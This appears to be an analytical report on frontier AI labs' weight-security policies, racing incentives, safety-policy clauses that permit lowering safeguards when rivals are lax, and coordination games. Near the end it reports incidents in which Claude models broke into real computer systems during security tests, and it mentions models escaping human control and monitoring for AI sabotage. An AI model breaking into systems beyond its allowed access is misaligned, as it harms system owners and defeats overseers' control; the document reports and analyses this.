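Falling behind also doesn't have to be a catastrophe for the company. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize that an early finish makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. Gan's formula gives a company a 44 percent chance of winning if it is six months ahead of two tied rivals, and a 30 percent chance if it is two months behind them. These percentages are only illustrative, because Gan chose the size of the advantage from finishing early to make the model fit an assumed speed of racing.

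Rivals may also react. In Gan's baseline, each of three companies puts half its computing power into research that makes models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If one company cuts that share to 10 percent, it finishes about ten months later. The other two cut theirs only to 46 percent, which by Gan's formula delays them by about half a month. The chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10 percent. Even if one company nearly stops this research, it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would.

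These results suggest that we can reasonably assume rivals keep their pace, though Gan finds that they might speed up slightly if the prize were smaller. The results also show that one company's slowdown can reduce the danger a little, even as the company loses its lead, because delay gives safety research more time. A count of months does not include this benefit. Gan's model covers speed but not theft.

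A developer that falls behind may become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations that the players lacked, but a company that adopted SL5 and lost its lead would face some of the same pressure to skip other precautions.

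Strong security might also intensify the race. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that security makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, because the loser can't soon steal the winner's model. The post presents this effect as plausible but does not claim that it outweighs the benefits of security.

In terms of the 2013 model, easy theft would work like lower enmity. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, and µ set to 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. But that calculation leaves out the danger from the stolen copy, because the team that has it might take no precautions.

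A state that can't steal a model may use force instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a US race to build AI far more capable than people, warns that America's adversaries may keep pace if espionage works and may use military force to stop the project if it doesn't. Whether a state would go that far over one company's model is very uncertain, and it would have less reason to while it could still steal the second-place company's model.

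## What do developers' own policies say about less careful rivals?

Several frontier developers say in their safety policies what they may do if a rival takes fewer precautions. Most of these clauses let the company depart from its own targets.

### The exit in the first proposal

METR and several advisers worked out the basic form of these policies in early 2023. A developer lists the dangerous abilities its models might gain and the safeguards it would need for each. If the safeguards aren't ready when a model gains one of these abilities, the developer stops making its models more capable until the safeguards are ready.

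The proposal also included an exit, which METR's policy director described in a conference talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). A developer could continue if it concluded that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that pausing would make things worse, for example because companies in other countries had equally dangerous models. It would then have to warn the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

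Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, that in October 2024 Anthropic loosened the conditions for lowering its own requirements. Under the new terms, it might do so if another developer had reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to invest significantly in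 persuading the US government to regulate.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

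This clause may soon change. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was writing a new version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

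It is hard to say what level of security OpenAI would be lowering. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework lists principles for security controls, but that nobody could work out a security level from them. If the target is this vague, a company can also fall short of it without invoking the exception for less careful rivals.

Google DeepMind commits to less in the first place. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it removed that sentence but kept the idea, calling its security levels recommendations, which "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". That is roughly true when developers have similar models, but not when one is far ahead. Google DeepMind may also choose a lower security level if a model is not meaningfully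 more capable than public models with weaker security. The passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce do not oblige it to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of the less secure rival.

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety policies, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models. Under Meta's February 2025 policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies built equally dangerous models, then on a literal reading neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other model.

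### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For the most capable models, those safeguards meant a future "ASL-4" security standard. Anthropic never clearly defined that standard, but Williams and Freund treat it as equivalent to RAND's SL4.

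Anthropic had already narrowed some of its lower standards. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect models under its ASL-2 standard against distillation, reasoning that those models were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter. Its ASL-3 standard originally required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic widened that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

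Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that lets anyone get past the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument is reasonable for an employee who wants to use the model privately, but weaker for one who posts the weights online, because a single leak would give a very large number of people a copy without safeguards.

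The old policy also had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement for a written explanation.

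Version 3.0 also moved SL4 out of Anthropic's commitments and into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky's main reason was that a company acting alone would fall behind without making the world safer.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. The old policy set demanding requirements that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less, while the new one sets modest requirements that Anthropic will raise only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when a rival does nothing. Anthropic would previously have had to decide to lower its standard and defend that decision in public, but now it can keep its current requirements, although it must still report on the risk.

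Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but they came to think that Anthropic had chosen the best of its realistic options. It could have kept the promise to pause and either fallen behind or used the exit. Using the exit would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund preferred an honest retreat to either option. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw less of a loss than other critics did.

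They still wanted more commitments that would hold regardless of what rivals did. For example, Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. A security budget would not depend on solving every technical problem first, and outsiders could check it more easily than a security level.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what every developer should do at each level of capability, alongside what Anthropic itself plans to do. Three of the four levels deal directly with stolen weights. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

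| What the models can do | What any developer should be able to argue | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Theft will not make individuals or small teams much more dangerous | At least its present ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same for well-funded teams, which probably requires roughly SL4 | Protections as strong as ASL-3 against a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
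| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | The same for teams backed by the most capable states, which again probably requires roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' goals and safeguards, and reports with outside review |

In the last row, Anthropic promises to look for ways to achieve "unprecedented levels of security", but not to achieve them by the time its models reach this level of capability. Its minimum is still ASL-3, which Anthropic says does not stop the most capable states.

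Even the recommended level, SL4, may be too low. It is meant to stop a state's routine operations, and a model that dramatically speeds up AI research is about as likely as anything to become a state's top priority. Anthropic never mentions SL5 in its policy, but it does write that security should match the strongest plausible attacker, so a developer following the recommendation carefully might conclude that it needed SL5.

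Anthropic would require less security if states agreed on safety rules. Developers and governments bound by a credible regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China joined, the recommended security level could fall considerably.

The threshold for automated research is no longer distant. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Two such years would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled the rate of progress.

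On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models have done. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

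An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

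Anthropic is therefore at or near the point where it thinks every developer should have roughly SL4, but it does not have SL4 itself. It has made progress on some of its own promises. In October, it reported that its automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards had met the target it had set. But those safeguards protect against misuse by customers and would not help once someone had stolen the weights.

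### Three scenarios for competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

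The second commitment covers a race between careful companies. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and will delay its own work until it can. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make such an argument.

The third commitment applies at any level of capability. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. A rival that reached SL5 could trigger this commitment. But Anthropic might argue that the same security would cost more for a company with more customers or a different network.

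None of the three commitments covers a close race against an insecure rival. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of a company that has stayed at SL3. The first commitment doesn't apply because the rival will soon have a similar model, and the second doesn't apply because the rival can't make a strong safety argument. If no competitor has a better safeguard to copy, the third doesn't apply either. Yet this is the situation that worries Anthropic most, and it is probably close to Anthropic's current situation.

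The policy allows Anthropic to be more careful than this. Since April 2026 it has included a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. That statement reassures people who trust the leadership, but everyone else has no way to tell whether Anthropic has failed to honor it.

If Anthropic continues in a situation like this, it must admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the risk is small next to other companies'. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, its next risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

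Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. When the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. This makes it harder for executives to use the argument casually, but the requirement depends on the company acknowledging that the argument mattered. If Anthropic concludes that its models are safe enough on their own, the chief executive and the officer can still decide without the Board or the Trust.

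### When is it fair to compare risks with a rival's?

Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk comparisons in general. It often makes sense to ask how much more harm someone could do with a model than with a search engine. But they are concerned about using a competitor's model as the baseline, which they think would look strange in most industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

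To use the argument honestly, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The second step is especially difficult for security because developers have good reasons to keep the details secret. RAND could not see Anthropic's internal systems when it assessed them, and a competitor would presumably see even less. A company that would save money by finding its rival insecure is also likely to interpret the evidence in favor of that finding.

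For the third step, Williams and colleagues consider someone who wants to misuse a model. For weaker safeguards at a second company to add no danger, that person must know about the first company's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

The argument applies somewhat better to theft by a state. A top intelligence service probably knows which companies have good models and which are easy to rob, and it can switch targets more easily than an amateur. The third condition is still doubtful, because one stolen model might be better at hacking and another at research, and each might reveal different methods. The argument also fails if the careful company is far ahead.

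The excuse that a rival is careless also fails for some other dangers, such as a company's own model escaping human control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

Even a company that judged every case correctly could help erode standards. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden form of this erosion, in which one company abandons a safeguard, many others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage, and the least responsible company then sets the standard for the whole industry.

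The gradual version is harder to notice. Suppose each of five companies relaxes its safeguards ten times, and each decision raises the total risk by only 2 percent. Each decision looks harmless, but after all fifty the risk is about 2.7 times as high. (The numbers are invented.) A company that compares itself only with its rivals' current safeguards would miss this, because those safeguards keep getting weaker. It would see the increase if it used a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023.

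OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival. If two companies both kept such a promise, they could not take turns undercutting each other. But any number of companies could still drop to just above the level of one careless developer, since OpenAI does not specify how much more protective it has to be.

Companies may also face legal trouble if they lower safeguards for this reason. A company that once protected against a danger would find it hard to claim later that it could not have foreseen it. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold all the owners liable. Williams and colleagues have not done a full legal analysis, so liability is only a possible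 deterrent.

### Why promises of extreme security are hard to write

Painter spends much of his time helping companies write these policies, and thinks they lead to better security. Without one, he says, executives tend to treat the security team as useful but separate from the real business. Once they have promised not to build a more capable model before security is ready, they can see that a weak security team may hold up their products, and they hire more people.

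The same link makes it hard to promise very high levels of security. Some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. Painter also notes that people disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state at all, or for how long. A company that promises to do so may in effect be promising to stop development.

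It is also hard to define when the promise should take effect. In early 2025, companies mostly argued that their models were safe because they couldn't yet do dangerous things. Painter warned that this was becoming difficult to show, since researchers were running out of tasks that models failed. Anthropic has since had the same trouble with its threshold for automated research, which it revised in April and again in July 2026, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a company is unsure whether it has reached the threshold, a promise to have SL5 by then doesn't give it a clear deadline.

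The terms of the exit are also unsettled. Painter wanted companies to settle what would count as calling for state intervention and how much they would have to tell the public. When a UK government representative asked what a company should request, Painter had no specific answer. He suggested legislation or emergency action, but preferred that governments design the rules, since they could be stricter than companies would be with themselves.

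He already thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else had. He most wanted to avoid companies pretending that they still had the risk under control. If several of them openly said that they could no longer manage it and were continuing only because of each other, governments might recognize a problem they know how to solve. So he was pleased when Google wrote that it might not follow its own rules if other companies didn't do the same. But unless governments act on such a warning, the company has only explained why it is continuing.

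### If a rival stays insecure

Suppose a rival is about to build a model that can do most AI research, and it makes no effort to go beyond SL3. A more careful company is slightly ahead. These are the least demanding courses that the clauses would allow it:

| Clause | What the careful company could do | What it would owe in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 2023 proposal | Continue past its own limit | Warn the authorities, the public and its staff, and call for intervention |
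| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its security to just above the rival's | Confirm the facts, announce the change and show that it is still more protective |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not apply its recommended security level | No specific duty in the clause |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Continue with its present ASL-3 protections | Report on the risk, with Board and Trust approval if the marginal risk argument plays a major role |

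None of these clauses would require its developer to adopt SL5 or to pause until it could. OpenAI's clause sets the strictest limit on paper on how far security may fall, but OpenAI would have trouble proving that a rival's security was weaker than its own, and it might have to reveal details of its defenses that would help an attacker. Anthropic's current policy requires more explanation than Google DeepMind's clause and gives people outside management a formal say, but it sets no deadline for better security.

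The companies have recently shown more restraint than these clauses require. Eadicicco reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on the same problems, and says this has put it at a competitive disadvantage.

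Neither company has made a lasting promise to keep to this restraint. Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) but still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. A pause in releases also does little to prevent theft if the company keeps using the unreleased model internally, because a state can steal the weights whether or not customers have access.

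## What can one developer do without adopting the highest level in full?

A developer that decides against working under SL5 today can still prepare for it. The buildings and chips take years to get ready, so it can start on them now. The rules that would slow research, such as the ban on interactive coding near the weights, can wait until it has a model that would be dangerous if stolen. Nevo, who recommends this approach to the US government, points out that readiness does not in itself slow AI progress. Preparing does cost money, and some of the buildings may turn out to be unnecessary.

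A developer that wants to be ready to switch to the highest level has to make the security rules easier to work under, as well as have the right buildings. Stein-Perlman has suggested that a developer should be able to switch within about three months, spending perhaps $10 billion plus $10 billion a year and slowing its research by 75 percent. These figures are examples of an acceptable maximum, not estimates, and the limit on the slowdown seems far too high for a developer in a close race. At a quarter of normal speed, the last three months of work would take a year, so a developer with a six-month lead would finish three months behind its rival. A 20 percent slowdown would delay it by only about three weeks.

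### What to do first

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman advises companies to focus for now on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that will let AI take over other security projects later. Stein-Perlman admits not knowing the details and relies on conversations with security specialists. But Thiergart and colleagues, who consulted security staff at the leading developers, also chose to start with the work that takes years.

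Talks with chipmakers should probably come first, because they cost little and a developer can't influence a chip's design once it is finished. Next, if the developer is building a data center anyway, it can include the shielding and secure rooms in the original plans. It must first decide what it is guarding against, because Thiergart and colleagues would apply fewer building rules to prevent only the theft of weights than to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas as well.

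A developer can begin vetting with the few people who would look after the weights. The draft standard requires two fully vetted people in every secure room, so a developer with only a handful of vetted people could open only a few rooms, even if everything else were ready.

A developer can take some useful steps quickly, such as removing model weights from researchers' own computers. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights there, including on laptops. An isolated data center achieves little if someone has another copy on a laptop. A developer can also ask a small team to try working under the strict rules, and measure how much they slow the work to learn how long the company could tolerate them.

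Much of the work of replacing insecure software can wait for better AI. But an AI system that rewrites a program needs a record of what else depends on that program, and it needs good automated tests to check the result. A developer could prepare both now.

Nevo's proposed government pilot sites could help a developer that runs out of time by serving as "emergency" secure facilities for a model found to be critical only after training. Nobody has built such a site yet.

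### When to switch

A developer gains most from SL5 when it has an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, so the natural time to start switching is when such a model is approaching. Because switching may take six months, the developer has to act on a forecast. Anthropic made such a judgment in November, when it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, but its policy did not require it to raise its security.

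A trigger based on full automation of research would probably come too late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A state would want to steal a model that made research three times faster, even if the model still needed human researchers.

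The developer may also fail to notice that it has reached the trigger. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Companies can miss much more obvious events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A three-month delay would use up half the time the SL5 Task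 Force allows for the switch.

If a developer switches to SL5 only after it has trained a model and recognized it as dangerous, the model will already have spent months on the ordinary network. Someone may have stolen the weights by then, and SL5 can't recover a stolen copy. To avoid this risk, the developer would have to switch before training the model, and would then work under the strict rules for longer.

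The company may also never switch. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a developer's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously risky model that is technically below the threshold, so the threshold may matter less than the leaders' judgment at the time. The leaders would be under pressure when they decide. If a rival is close behind, every argument against adopting SL5 alone will still apply, and the company will have more money at stake than it does now.

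A developer could reduce this danger by setting a date for the switch to happen by default and letting only people without a financial stake postpone it. They might still postpone it, but they would have to give a reason, whereas under an ordinary trigger the company can delay by not deciding.

### Limits on outgoing data

One partial measure is to limit how fast data can leave a developer's systems, as Anthropic does. SL5 would include a similar limit, so a developer that adopts one now has made a start on SL5.

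Karnofsky considers the limit a fairly good bet but sees room for debate, because he worries that Anthropic neglected ordinary security work. The company's old safety policy led it to expand its security work, which he thinks was good, but also to put much of its effort into a few measures, above all the limit.

Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the policy didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier requirement without the data limit. If he is right, the limit mainly adds protection against attackers the company doesn't promise to stop.

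How much protection it adds depends on how quickly someone responds. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could compress the model to a tenth of its size, which would cut the 18-day transfer in the earlier example to less than two days. A thief who started on a Friday night might finish before the security team returned on Monday.

Other measures can detect an attack sooner. In 2024, Anthropic planned to place fake model weights in its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so any attempt is suspicious. Anthropic has not reported catching a thief with either the fake weights or the data limit. The lack of reports is weak evidence about how well they work, because a company might not disclose a success, and a measure that deters an attacker leaves nothing to report.

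### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which replaced the promise in its old policy to have safeguards ready before building more capable models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. Two of the four main security goals are research projects that the company calls "moonshots".

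| Goal | Due date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype of research under extreme security | September 30, 2026, moved from May 15 | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for checking that answers come from the intended model | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
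| Most of a long list of ordinary security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Still open, with goals added for data centers |

The first project comes closer than any other public work to measuring the slowdown from SL5. Anthropic built small test environments and ran real types of work in them to see how much productivity it would lose, but it has not given a figure. It has also listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them in its actual systems.

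In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October, it said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The two statements are compatible, because running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing all the research that way. Still, the company seems to have become more optimistic.

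The second project is a prototype that protects against tampering. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might secretly replace a model with an altered version, so the prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and revised goals, also lists projects that the company considered in February but did not choose. One was a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs. Another would have had staff use models only through controlled interfaces, even for research and training, so that they never handled the raw weights. Both would have helped the company prepare for SL5.

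The central records are meant to let AI systems search for signs of theft or sabotage, by people or by other AI systems. They would make the data limit more useful, because a limit only gives someone more time to notice a theft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic has until January 1 to close that gap. The records will also need strong protection, since a complete account of how a company develops its models would be very useful to a rival.

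Anthropic may meet the last goal late. In February, it thought its models might automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. It has since declared that it reached the threshold for automated research, but the ordinary security improvements are not due until next July.

### Weights or everything else?

Anthropic postponed its extreme-security prototype in May to speed up ordinary improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It argues that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right. Karnofsky, who doubts that weight theft is the most important security problem, has also come to appreciate how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers.

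The known incidents mostly support them, since better everyday security could have prevented both the contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview and Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. But these incidents are weaker evidence about states, whose thefts are less likely to become known.

A developer can also make its weights safer through ordinary improvements, such as securing staff computers and reducing their access. These help against both insiders and outsiders, because an attacker who takes over an employee's computer can do whatever that employee is allowed to do. Stein-Perlman therefore criticizes Anthropic for excluding many insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, since a company that is vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

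But even many ordinary improvements won't reach SL5. A well-run company with standard chips in a standard data center would still be vulnerable to a top-priority operation by a capable state.

Thiergart adds that sabotage remains a threat even if the state has caught up. When AI systems do most of the research, a few weeks of lost progress might decide the race, so a state would have a strong reason to damage a competitor's models. This supports Karnofsky's concern about tampering, but it is also a reason to use isolated networks and secure hardware, which make tampering harder.

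A developer can mostly avoid choosing between the two by looking at how long each job takes. Security engineers can spend most of their time on today's weaknesses while other staff negotiate with chipmakers and plan buildings. Anthropic's decision in May was reasonable for daily protection, but it delayed a small experiment on the slowdown by four and a half months. The experiment's result would help the company decide whether and when to adopt SL5.

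### Saying openly how far security falls short

Stein-Perlman also proposes that each company state what security it would adopt if it had no competitors. A company that did less would say so and call loudly for all frontier developers to improve together. This requires no new technology. Stein-Perlman expects that, without competitors, companies would choose SL5 for AI that makes their staff ten times faster.

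No company has done all of this. Anthropic comes closest. It has recommended standards for the whole industry and admitted that it cannot yet stop the most capable states. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires its risk reports to discuss whether the company meets the recommended standards. But those standards reach only roughly SL4, so Anthropic could one day say that it had followed its own advice while a determined state could still steal its best model.

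Google DeepMind recommends levels up to about SL4, but in 2025 Stein-Perlman found nothing in its policy that would let outsiders check whether it met them. OpenAI's target was too vague for outsiders to tell how far the company fell short.

If a company admits a security shortfall without giving details, a state learns little that it couldn't learn by probing the company's defenses. The admission probably harms the company's reputation more than its security. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Customers and courts could draw the same conclusion.

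Critics have responded differently to Anthropic's openness. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of its risk reports. The August report included some alarming disclosures, but Mowshowitz came away with a somewhat better opinion of the company because it had not been obliged to make them. Casar's letter calls what Anthropic disclosed about its testing incidents "troubling on its own terms" and demands more. A company that disclosed less might have avoided such a letter, so less open rivals have a reason to stay quiet.

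## Could developers raise security together?

A developer that won't adopt SL5 alone might still adopt it alongside its rivals. Whether they could agree depends on each developer's preferences, which game theorists often set out in payoff tables.

### Three versions of the game

Suppose two American developers, A and B, are level with each other and six months ahead of a hostile state. The state can always steal from a company without SL5 and never from a company that has it. As in the earlier example, SL5 delays a company by three months.

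If both developers adopt SL5, they finish together, three months ahead of the state. If neither does, the state steals a model and all three finish together. If only A does, the state steals from B, and A finishes three months behind B and the state.

Suppose each company values a month's lead over the other company twice as much as a month's lead over the state. Each score in the table is the weighted sum of a company's leads in months, with A's score first.

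| | B adopts SL5 | B stays lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts SL5 | 3, 3 | −9, 6 |
| A stays lax | 6, −9 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A scores more by staying lax, and the same is true for B. So both stay lax and score 0, although each would have scored 3 if both had adopted SL5. An agreement would help them both, but only if something stopped them from cheating.

If the companies care only about their lead over the state, the scores change:

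| | B adopts SL5 | B stays lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts SL5 | 3, 3 | −3, 0 |
| A stays lax | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game. If A expects B to adopt SL5, it does best by adopting it too, but if it expects B to stay lax, it should stay lax as well. With these scores, A should adopt SL5 if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to. If A also values a month's lead over B half as much as a month's lead over the state, that threshold rises to 75 percent. If A values the two leads equally, it has no reason to prefer SL5 even when it is certain that B will adopt it. If it values a lead over B more, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

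In the third version, A still cares only about the state, but B cares only about beating A:

| | B adopts SL5 | B stays lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A adopts SL5 | 3, 0 | −3, 3 |
| A stays lax | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Developer B keeps its security lax whatever A does, and sees A's slowdown as a chance to get ahead. B would gain nothing from even a perfectly enforced agreement, because its payoff is 0 whether both developers adopt SL5 or neither does, and SL5 costs money. B would join only if someone paid or forced it to.

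Agreement gets harder with more companies, since a state needs only one lax company to steal from. If five rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five did would be 59 percent.

### Which game are developers playing?

Karnofsky thinks the real situation resembles the third version. He writes that it doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see any slowdown by one developer as an opportunity. He doesn't name the companies, and he allows that this could change.

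The legal researcher Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes the more common view that developers face a collective action problem. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and others, who wrote in 2019 that all developers would be better off cooperating, but that each believes it gains by defecting. Felstead's example is a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. This explanation is reasonable, but developers would have ignored the letter in any of the three games.

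More recent evidence weighs somewhat against Karnofsky, who had said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk were privately worried. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed the same day.

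But a company that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to sound cooperative even if it plans to keep going. Actions that involve a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's recent pause in training its most capable models, are better evidence of willingness to cooperate. Huamani doesn't mention anyone from Meta or a Chinese company among those who agreed.
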